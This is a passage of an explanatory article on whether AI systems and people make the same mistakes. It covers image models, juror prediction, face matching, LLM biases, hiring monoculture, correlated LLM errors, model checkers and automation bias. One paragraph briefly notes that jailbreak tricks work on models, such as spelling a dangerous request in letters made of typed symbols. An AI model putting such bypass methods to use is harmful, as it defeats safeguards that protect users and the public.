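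The scores fell into four groups. In the first, people did about as well as on clear pictures. They did worse in the second (moderately hard) and worse still in the third (very hard). The researchers left the fourth group out of the model comparison because people were only guessing, and guessing produces no shared pattern of errors.

Xu and colleagues also measured whether people and models gave the same wrong answers. They used misclassification agreement, which is kappa calculated from the labels chosen for only the pictures that both got wrong. If two viewers are both wrong about 100 pictures and choose the same wrong label for 40, when chance would produce 10 matches, their misclassification agreement is (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.33.

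To rank the models, the researchers averaged the two measures and divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people. On moderately hard pictures, the errors of CNNs and vision-language models (which learn from pictures paired with text) were more human-like than those of vision transformers, a newer type of image model. On very hard pictures, vision transformers ranked about level with vision-language models, and both ranked above CNNs. The CNNs' error consistency with people fell almost to zero on very blurred and very noisy pictures.

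Higher accuracy again did not bring more human-like errors. Vision transformers were often more accurate than CNNs on clear pictures, but they made the least human-like errors on moderately hard ones. Testing only mild distortions would not have revealed how far the CNNs diverged from people on severe ones.

On the combined score, no model's mistakes matched people's nearly as closely as people's mistakes matched each other's. But the two measures did not always agree. On moderately hard pictures, several models came close to people in which wrong label they chose. Xu and colleagues suggest that a mild distortion can create a "false lead" that leads people and machines to the same wrong answer. With strongly reduced contrast, people largely agreed on which pictures they could recognise but not on what they mistook the others for.

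The study had only four participants for each level of distortion, so the human baseline is uncertain. The families of models differ in both training and design, and the researchers can't tell which explains the results. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, and current chatbots that accept images could behave differently.

### Predicting jurors' verdicts

Human and machine errors can overlap much more when the task is to predict something that hasn't happened yet, as many decision systems do. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) recruited mock jurors online, asked about their backgrounds and attitudes, and had them decide a wrongful dismissal case. Three professional jury consultants read the questionnaires and predicted which side each juror would favour. The researchers trained two models on 273 jurors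 and tested them on another 137.

The consultants' majority vote was right about 69.3% of the jurors in the test. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right about 81.8%. The published results imply these counts:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants right | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Consultants wrong | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Total | 112 | 25 | 137 |

The consultants had also misjudged 21 of the 25 jurors whom the model got wrong. If the errors had been independent, the model and the consultants would have shared about eight. Error consistency was 0.52, and given the gap in accuracy between the model and the consultants, it could not have exceeded 0.67. The other model, which predicts from the most similar jurors in the training data, shared 18 of its 28 errors with the consultants and had an error consistency of 0.36.

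Murthy and colleagues conclude that the models make "systematically different" judgements from the consultants, partly because McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.001 for the random forest. The test compares the 21 jurors whom only the consultants got wrong with the 4 whom only the model got wrong. The result is good evidence that the model was more accurate, but it can't show that the two fail on different cases. If each had made 21 errors of its own, they would have differed on many more jurors, but the result would not have been significant.

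The consultants agreed with one another more than with the model. Kappa for their predictions was 0.76, corrected for how often each consultant predicted each verdict rather than how often each was right. If every consultant was about as accurate as the majority vote, this kappa corresponds to an error consistency of roughly 0.7.

Much of the overlap in errors may come from jurors whose votes don't match their questionnaire answers. If a juror's answers strongly suggest sympathy for employees but the juror votes for the employer, anyone who reads the questionnaire sensibly will predict the wrong vote. Two forecasters who made the best possible use of the same information would share all their errors, even if their methods were different. Consultants in a real trial also hear jurors speak, which could help them predict the votes of some of the 21 jurors that everyone misjudged. The experiment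 covered one invented dispute, so it doesn't show how large the overlap would be in other trials.

### Matching faces

*Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios* (Estévez Almenzar, 2025) compared people with two face recognition models at deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. The models' joint accuracy was 93.5%. People then judged all 363 pairs on which the models had made errors and a sample of 180 on which they had been right. Three people judged each pair, and their average answer counted as the human decision.

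The overlap depended on the kind of error. The machine had wrongly matched 126 pairs of different people, and the human groups repeated only 6 of those errors, or 4.8%. People missed the match in about 30% of the pairs that showed the same person. These misses were concentrated among the pairs the models had also missed, and were most likely when both models had missed the match.

The 4.8% figure makes people look somewhat more accurate than they were, because they leaned towards answering "different". Someone who always gave that answer would have corrected all 126 false matches and missed every true one. The participants did much better than that, recognising about 70% of the same-person pairs, most of which at least one model had missed. They were also less sure about the machine's false matches than about pairs it had correctly told apart. So some pairs were difficult for both people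 and the machine, even where only the machine was wrong.

Apparent gender and ethnicity seem to explain part of the difference. People were more confident in rejecting a false match when the two faces differed in gender expression or ethnic appearance, so some of the machine's false matches paired people whom hardly anyone would confuse. But the participants weren't trained examiners. The sample also contained far more machine errors than ordinary use would produce, so an evaluator would have to reweight the results before calculating error consistency for all pairs.

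Estévez Almenzar also looked for "non-human errors" in a model that identified breeds of cats and dogs with 93% accuracy. Only 8 of its 241 errors were absurd ones that confused a cat with a dog, such as labelling a Chihuahua an Abyssinian cat. The other 233 confused two breeds of the same animal. No people took this test, so we don't know how many of those 233 errors a person would have made.

The dissertation's experiments on predicting violent reoffending studied how people respond to a machine's advice. The researchers fixed the accuracy of that advice at levels such as 95%, 50% or 5%, so we can learn nothing about real risk tools by comparing the machine's errors with human errors.

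### Human biases in language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up human habits of judgement. Researchers usually check this by giving models experiments that psychologists designed for people. These experiments test whether models and people are biased in the same direction, but most do not compare their answers on individual cases.

Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 common biases that matter in running a business. According to *AI Thinks Like Us*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the models made human-like mistakes in about half of the tests. They showed overconfidence and the hot-hand fallacy (the belief that a streak will continue). An earlier version of the paper also reported confirmation bias (favoring evidence that supports existing beliefs).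 The models did not neglect base rates or show the sunk cost fallacy (continuing a failing project because money has already been spent on it).

Base-rate problems are common in statistics teaching, so a model that answers one correctly may have learned the textbook answer without being able to apply the principle to an unfamiliar decision. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, warn against treating a lack of bias as proof of good judgement.

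In moral decisions, some model biases are amplified human biases and others are new. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models in the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

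People often show omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good. The models showed it more strongly. A second experiment with 490 people confirmed this and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not have. A model that answers "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" gives contradictory advice.

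Cheung and colleagues also found that the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but few would call this an error. Whether omission bias is an error is also debatable, because some moral theories treat causing harm as worse than allowing it. The "no" bias is the clearest mistake, since no moral theory makes the right action depend on how somebody phrases the question.

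Comparing one model with many people can exaggerate the model's bias. If 60% of people would choose inaction in each dilemma and a model always gives the majority's answer, the model will choose inaction 100% of the time and look much more biased than people on average. Still, someone who relies on its advice will get a more one-sided view than they would by asking several friends.

The format of a test can also produce a false result. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about those judgements do not hold up. Anyone who claims that a model shares a human bias should therefore repeat the test with the options reordered and relabelled.

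### The right calculation and the wrong order

A bias in ordering stock is easier to judge than a moral bias because a formula gives the best decision. Suppose a shop buys newspapers for £3 and sells them for £12, and unsold copies are worthless. Ordering one copy too few loses £9 of profit, and ordering one too many loses £3. The shop should order enough to meet demand on 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, of days. If demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, that means 75 copies. If the papers cost £9 instead, the best order is 25.

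People tend to order too little stock when the profit margin is high and too much when it is low. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small model LLaMA-8B on this task over 15 rounds, giving them sales and profit figures after each. Co-author Chen Zhi described the results in CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*. The models had the same bias as people, often more strongly. In the low-margin setting, GPT-4's over-ordering was 70% greater than people's. The models also adjusted their orders toward the latest sales figure more than people did. When demand was most volatile, they changed their orders constantly, while people did so less than 40% of the time.

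GPT-4 often calculated the best order correctly in its written reasoning but then chose a different one, citing the need to manage risk, even when no possible order could lose money. Chen concludes that more intelligence can bring more irrationality, but three models are too few to establish a trend. GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4, followed simple formulas and ordered more steadily.

All the models named in these bias experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Chen says he and his colleagues have also found biases in newer models, though the causes are not always the same and some of the errors are new. A list of biases found in GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to the faults of a system a company buys today.

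### Are AI mistakes unlike human ones?

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that weirdness, rather than frequency or severity, distinguishes AI errors from human ones. Human errors tend to cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing the subject. A language model, they write, might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it will sound equally confident about both. Safeguards such as counting surgical instruments after an operation were designed for mistakes people make, and Schneier and Sanders think AI needs new ones designed for its own.

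Their essay relies on examples, and newer measurements contradict part of it. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence was a good guide to which of its answers were wrong. Hägele and colleagues found that models made more errors on questions that took more reasoning, so the errors were not spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Schneier and Sanders themselves list several human-like weaknesses. Models are sensitive to how a question is worded, as people are in opinion polls, and some tricks that get a model to break its rules resemble those of con artists. Other tricks would not fool a person, such as spelling out a dangerous request in letters made of typed symbols.

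Whether people and machines fail on different cases seems to depend on why the cases are hard. The distorted pictures still contained enough information for many viewers to recognise them, and people and models used that information differently. The juror questionnaires sometimes pointed to the wrong verdict, which misled both the consultants and the model. Sepsis prediction probably involves both kinds of difficulty. A doctor who notices something that isn't in the chart may catch an illness that the alert misses, but if she has only the chart, she will probably miss many of the same patients. The bias experiments with language models can't show whether models and people fail on the same cases, because a model and a group of people can have the same average bias and still disagree about most individual dilemmas.

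The claim that machines give different wrong answers is the weakest of the three as a general rule. On moderately hard pictures, several image models came close to people in their choice of wrong label, and language models often err in the same direction as people, but by more. Bizarre answers occur, and a single one can do great harm. But only 8 of the breed classifier's 241 errors confused cats and dogs, which suggests that bizarre answers can be a small share of the total.

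There is better evidence that machines often fail for different reasons. Converting an image from JPEG to PNG made the kidney model useless, although a doctor would see the same kidney. Changing the form of a question reversed some models' moral advice but not people's. Even a shared bias can have different causes. A shopkeeper who orders too many newspapers may never have worked out the right number, whereas GPT-4 often worked it out and still ordered the wrong number. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-4's written reasoning may not reveal what determined the order. Giving the models the formula improved their orders significantly, but a company would also have to check that the final order matched the model's own calculation.

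## Testing whether different systems make the same mistakes

An evaluator can compare two machines case by case, just as they would compare a machine with a person. This matters whenever someone relies on a second system to make up for the first one's mistakes. An applicant whom one employer's system wrongly rejects can apply to another employer, and a bank can have a second model check the first, but neither helps if both systems make the same mistake.

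Suppose four employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, all four will reject 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, of the people who apply to all of them. If the employers share a model, all four will reject the same 50%. An audit of any one employer would find a 50% rejection rate either way. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar models.

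Shared errors also limit what an evaluator can gain from averaging or voting. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard formula for how many independent votes a group of N is worth, if any two votes have a correlation of ρ:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The same formula applies to averages of equally reliable estimates. If their correlation is 0.5, nine estimates are worth only 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.

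### Choosing an independence baseline

An evaluator tests for shared errors as error consistency does, by comparing the observed results with those expected if the systems erred independently. For joint failures, the simplest baseline is the product of the systems' separate failure rates, as in the 6.25% above.

Here too, a mix of easy and hard cases can look like shared errors. Suppose half of the applicants have an 80% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half have a 20% chance. Each employer still rejects 50% overall and decides independently about each person. But all four employers will reject (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴)/2, or 20.6%, of applicants. An evaluator who expected 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, might wrongly conclude that the employers share an algorithm.

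### One vendor, 156 employers

The largest study of monoculture in real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), concerns pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. It covers about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommends anyone who scores above 0.5, which is 58.2% of applicants on average. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because a position attracts about 2,400 applications and recruiters are unlikely to look at people the model didn't recommend.

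The researchers first looked for racial disparities. American guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a possible sign of discrimination, or "adverse impact", if it is below 80% of the highest rate for any group and the difference is statistically significant.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
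| Positions with adverse impact | 47 | 82 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the group's applications made to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

In the pooled data, the recommendation rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for white applicants, which passes the test. Separate tests of each position, corrected for the number of tests, found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Recommending every group at the highest group's rate in those positions would have added 11,513 recommended applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

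Pooling can hide such gaps if a vendor's models favour a group for some jobs and disfavour it for others. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in Smith's interview *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026) that they found roughly this. But only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so the large gaps were probably hidden more by averaging them with the many small ones than by large gaps in opposite directions cancelling out.

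The models never received an applicant's race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each one. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and that the employees the models learned from were not very diverse. The study can't test either idea. It also has no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so it doesn't establish that the disparities were illegal or that a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did, so they expect that they undercounted the affected positions and people.

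### Applicants rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues then counted the people whom the models recommended for none of the positions they had applied to. These people made up 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers used a more careful baseline, which multiplies the actual rejection rates of the positions each person chose, and the observed figures were still significantly higher for every number of applications. The 4% represents few people, because only 522 applied to exactly ten positions, while 35,712 applied to four.

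Companies shared 42 models, but very few people applied to two companies that used the same one. The excess therefore comes mostly from different models that gave similar results.

One reason for the similarity is that the models share inputs. Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for each new application. A drawback of using one vendor is that someone who plays badly because of a headache may be at a disadvantage with every employer they apply to in that period, whereas separate tests would let them try again each time.

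But differences between applicants could produce the same figures without a shared vendor. Suppose 16% of applicants had an 87% chance of rejection at every position, everyone else had a 33% chance, and each decision was otherwise independent. The average rejection rate would be about 42%, and the share rejected everywhere would be 10% after four applications and 4% after ten, as in the real data. People who find a job also tend to stop applying, so those who send ten applications may include a larger share of people who are repeatedly rejected.

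A simulation in the same study avoids this last problem. The researchers took a random sample of applicants and had pymetrics score 939 of them with 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was unacceptable to all of them, though a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter. Because nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers then drew models at random from a narrower set for each person, consisting of the models that person had faced and any others that shared applicants with those models. Applicants needed to submit 25 applications to bring the share with no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

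The simulation gives a good estimate of how much the models' decisions overlap, but it can't show whether the overlap comes from a shared flaw in the models or from real differences in suitability. A person whom most models reject may have traits that pymetrics wrongly undervalues, or may be a weaker candidate for most of these jobs.

### What fictitious applicants can show

To support their baseline, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which the employers did not share a single vendor. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, randomly varying signals of race, sex, age and other traits. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

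In these data, the independence baseline predicted the share of applicants rejected everywhere quite accurately:

| Applications | Applicants | Baseline | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

A test covering every number of applications found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.69). Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be a distinctive feature of centralized algorithmic screening.

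That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment used fictitious résumés designed to be equally appealing apart from the traits being tested. Real applicants differ in ability, experience and much else, and these differences make outcomes correlate under any competent screener, human or machine. The racial gap in the experiment is far too small to have the same effect. If white applicants had a 75% chance of rejection and Black applicants 77%, the share rejected by four employers would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point above the baseline.

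The "applicants" in the reanalysis are also artificial. The experimenters generally didn't send the same résumé to more than one position, so Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés as one person's if they shared a name and several other traits. If other details changed between applications, a single algorithm used by all 108 companies could have given one such "person" different results. Some of the companies probably used algorithms, but nobody knows which or how many.

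The contrast confirms that multiplying rejection rates gives the right answer when applicants are nearly interchangeable, so the formula didn't produce the excess at pymetrics. It is also evidence that these employers didn't all react to the same names strongly enough to shut some applicants out. But it can't show that fewer of pymetrics' applicants would have been rejected everywhere if separate recruiters had assessed them. To test that, researchers would need to have the same real applicants assessed twice, once by one vendor for every employer and once by a different assessor for each employer. Bana acknowledges in Smith's interview that the paper contains no causal evidence.

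### How much harm monoculture does

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of exclusion from a whole sector, and conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics suppose. One argument for this view is that employers with vacancies have to hire somebody. If 30 employers each need one person and all want the same candidate, 29 of them will have to move down their lists.

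Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated both sides of this argument with 20 language models that scored real résumés. In the first simulation, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If all employers use one model, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. With 20 employers using a mixture of models, about 20% got none, while with random choices the figure would have been 0.3%. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion but left far more than independence would. (Some of those 20% may simply have been unsuitable for the job.)

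In the second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. When every employer used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better on average, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose among them. People who could send only a few applications were also less disadvantaged. But employers were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. So monoculture may not reduce the number of people in work, but it affects which people get jobs, and an error in the shared model will harm the same people each time.

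### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues also measured errors on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

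The one-third baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting, which a good examiner tries to avoid. If three-quarters of wrong answers went to one option and the rest were split evenly between the other two, independent models that both answered wrongly would match 59% of the time. Tempting options can't explain every case, though. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated any link between them.

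*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both datasets with a baseline that gives every question its own difficulty. As with hard and easy applicants, differences in difficulty accounted for much of the excess agreement, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the baseline predicted.

Adjusting for difficulty can also hide shared mistakes. In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, and those models appeared to be unrelated. The correlations between them appeared only after the researchers added models from other companies. If a group of similar models all fail a question, the analysis classes the question as hard and treats their shared failure as expected. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. An evaluator should therefore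 report results with and without an adjustment for difficulty, and include models of very different kinds.

It helps to measure difficulty without using the models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of language models that label text, sorts items by how much human labellers disagreed about them. It then simulates how accurate a majority vote would be if the models erred independently within each level of difficulty, and compares this with the accuracy of the real vote. The remaining gap is better evidence of shared errors, although people and models may find different items hard.

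### Why voting often disappoints

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of them correctly. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one model answered 98.4% of them correctly.

Some of the 15 models were weak, the worst with an accuracy of 57.7%, but that alone doesn't explain the result. If models with the same accuracies had made independent errors, the vote would have been correct about 99% of the time, and all 15 models would have been correct together on about 1% of questions. In fact, all 15 were correct on 31%. Voting can work even when most models are wrong, as long as their wrong answers are scattered, but here the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87%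 of the time on average.

Some of the shared errors came from the questions themselves. Among the hardest were several that referred to a document the models hadn't received, one about a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one with a misprinted answer. Any set of models would fail these together. Manrique and colleagues also report that models clustered by ability rather than by company. But the clustering used all answers, including correct ones, and accurate models necessarily agree often, so it is weak evidence about shared mistakes.

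Two other studies found similar limits. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a vote of 17 models that answer questions about pictures was right 86.7% of the time, and the best single model 86.3%. On 2.5% of the questions the best model was right and the majority wrong, partly because five of the 17 models belonged to one family and tended to make the same errors. In *STRIVE* (2026), a jury of five weaker models got 33% of 30 hard items right, while its best member got 47%. This could happen without shared errors, because a majority vote tends to make things worse when most voters are wrong more often than right. But a jury of six stronger models also scored nine points lower than its best member.

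Averaging repeated answers from one model removes a different kind of error than averaging answers from several models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unknown quantities. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average, so averaging them would remove noise. But the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 once the researchers reduced the influence of extreme cases. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. The shared part of the error is a bias, which averaging more of these models does not remove.

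### Three forecasters or one

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training were removed. Spiro concludes that the three models work as a single oracle with some noise, worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. By the formula above, three forecasters with this correlation are worth only 1.18, and 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of them.

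A correlation of 0.77 is less striking than it sounds, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen and two forecasters independently pick random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but takes those figures from earlier research. A fair comparison would use individual people's forecasts of the same 568 events.

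The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus community's combined forecasts were much more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, so many of the models' errors were probably avoidable.

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict. But they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence. For every 10-point gap between the models' forecast and the community's earlier one, the community moved an estimated extra 0.2 points towards the models, with a 95% interval from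 −0.3 to 0.7. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so it can't rule out a small one. Metaculus users are skilled forecasters, and less experienced people might rely on a model more.

### Using a second model as a check

A company that has one model check another usually accepts a decision when the two models agree and sends it to a person when they don't. Suppose each model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

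| | Independent errors | 60 errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Models agree | 820 | 920 |
| Agree and both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Error rate when they agree | 1.2% | 6.5% |

If the two models share 60 errors, the second catches only 40 of the first model's 100 mistakes. The company may not notice, because the models agree more often, which makes the check appear to work.

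The same problem distorts evaluations in which one language model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. This overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves. Evaluators should first check a judge's marks against correct answers for each model it will assess.

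For the same reason, the most accurate second model isn't always the best choice. In the example, a checker with 80% accuracy and independent errors would catch 80 of the first model's mistakes, twice as many as the 90% accurate model. It would also wrongly dispute 180 correct decisions, so a person would have to settle 260 disagreements instead of 80. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm a missed error does and the value of the person's time.

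Using a second company's model to check the first offers limited protection, since models from different companies can share most of their wrong answers. A buyer should run both models on a sample of its own cases with known outcomes and count how many of the first model's errors the second one catches. It should repeat the count after upgrading either model, because more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. An upgrade can therefore reduce the number of mistakes while making those that remain harder to catch. A check that uses different information, such as looking up the text of a law the model has cited, may catch errors that a second model relying only on its training would repeat.

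## Measuring errors when a person reviews the machine's decision

A person who reviews a machine's decisions can correct its mistakes but can also reverse correct decisions. Suppose a machine is wrong in 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer corrects 30 of those errors but overrides 45 of the 900 correct decisions. The number of errors rises to 100 − 30 + 45 = 115. Review would have reduced the number of errors only if the reviewer had corrected more than 45.

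This reviewer has some skill. She reverses 30% of the wrong decisions and only 5% of the correct ones, so she is six times as likely to step in when the machine is wrong. That isn't enough, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. If the machine's accuracy is a, review reduces errors only when

correction rate / wrongful override rate > a / (1 − a)

The ratio must exceed 2.3 for a machine that is 70% accurate, 9 for one that is 90% accurate, and 99 for one that is 99% accurate. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from removing errors to adding them as the machine improves.

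An error count treats all errors as equally harmful. The hypothetical hospital decided that a missed case of sepsis does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. If the reviewer's 30 corrections fixed missed cases and her 45 wrongful overrides created false alarms, review would prevent 270 units of harm and add 45, even though total errors rose. If she had instead cancelled 30 false alarms and 45 true alerts, review would have prevented 30 units and added 405.

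### Attributing a wrong final decision

Besides the correct answer, an evaluator needs three records for each case: the machine's output, the reviewer's judgement before seeing it, and the final decision. In the example, they might divide the 115 errors like this:

| | Reviewer at first | Machine | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer gave way to a wrong output | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 30 |
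| Both were wrong from the start | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40 |
| Reviewer overrode a correct output | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 45 |

Without a record of the reviewer's first judgement, an evaluator can't tell the top two rows apart and might blame automation bias for all 70 errors that the reviewer let pass. Hiding the machine's output until she has made up her mind might prevent some of the 30 errors where she was right at first, but not the 40 where she was wrong from the start. Preventing those would take better information or a more expert reviewer.

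Some errors never reach the reviewer. A nurse who sees only the patients flagged by a sepsis alert can dismiss false alarms, but she can't catch the ill patients it misses. To measure those misses, the evaluator has to sample unflagged cases too. Another problem is selective labels, where the outcome is known only for some decisions. If a loan officer overrides the machine's approval, nobody learns whether the officer was right, because the applicant never gets a loan to repay.

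In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They recorded three answers each time: the physician's own, a language model's, and the physician's final answer after seeing the model's answer and the sources it cited. Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

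The published counts imply that the model alone was right in 644 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 errors and got 67 of its 644 correct answers wrong, which left 128 errors:

- In 61 cases, the physician was wrong at first and stayed wrong although the model was right.
- In 44, both were wrong from the start.
- In 17, the physician gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong one.
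- In 6, the physician moved from a right answer to a wrong one although the model had agreed with the right one.

Physicians' failure to take good advice from the model caused almost half of the final errors, and automation bias caused about an eighth. The model helped the physicians, but their final answers were less accurate than the model's own. The exam-style questions came from public collections, so the model may have been trained on them. There was also no patient to examine, whereas physicians in a clinic might have information that the model lacks.

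### Measuring automation bias

The 17 right answers that physicians abandoned are 2.3% of all decisions, 18% of the cases where the model was wrong, and 35% of the cases where the model was wrong and the physician had been right. The last figure is the best measure of automation bias, because only in those cases could wrong advice overturn a right answer. The 2.3% would fall if the model made fewer errors, even if physicians were just as likely to follow wrong advice. Anyone comparing rates from different studies should check each rate's denominator.

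Asking reviewers for a first judgement, before they see the machine's advice, can change how they respond to it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports face-matching experiments, cites preliminary evidence that people follow wrong advice less often if they decide first. An audit may therefore understate automation bias if it asks for a first judgement and everyday work doesn't.

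*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) avoided this problem by running an AI assistant in every consultation and randomly choosing whether the doctor saw its suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestions were shown and 38.8% where they were hidden, after statistical adjustment. If those estimates are right, about two-thirds of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have happened even if the doctors had not seen them.

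The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the study is better evidence for the method than for the size of the effect. Doctors included a correct diagnosis among their three guesses in 74.6% of consultations with the display and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Evaluators can also plant errors in the system's recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial run in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on those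 three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. However, most systems that a hospital would buy are wrong less than half the time, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

For numerical judgements, an evaluator can measure how far people move towards the advice:

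weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

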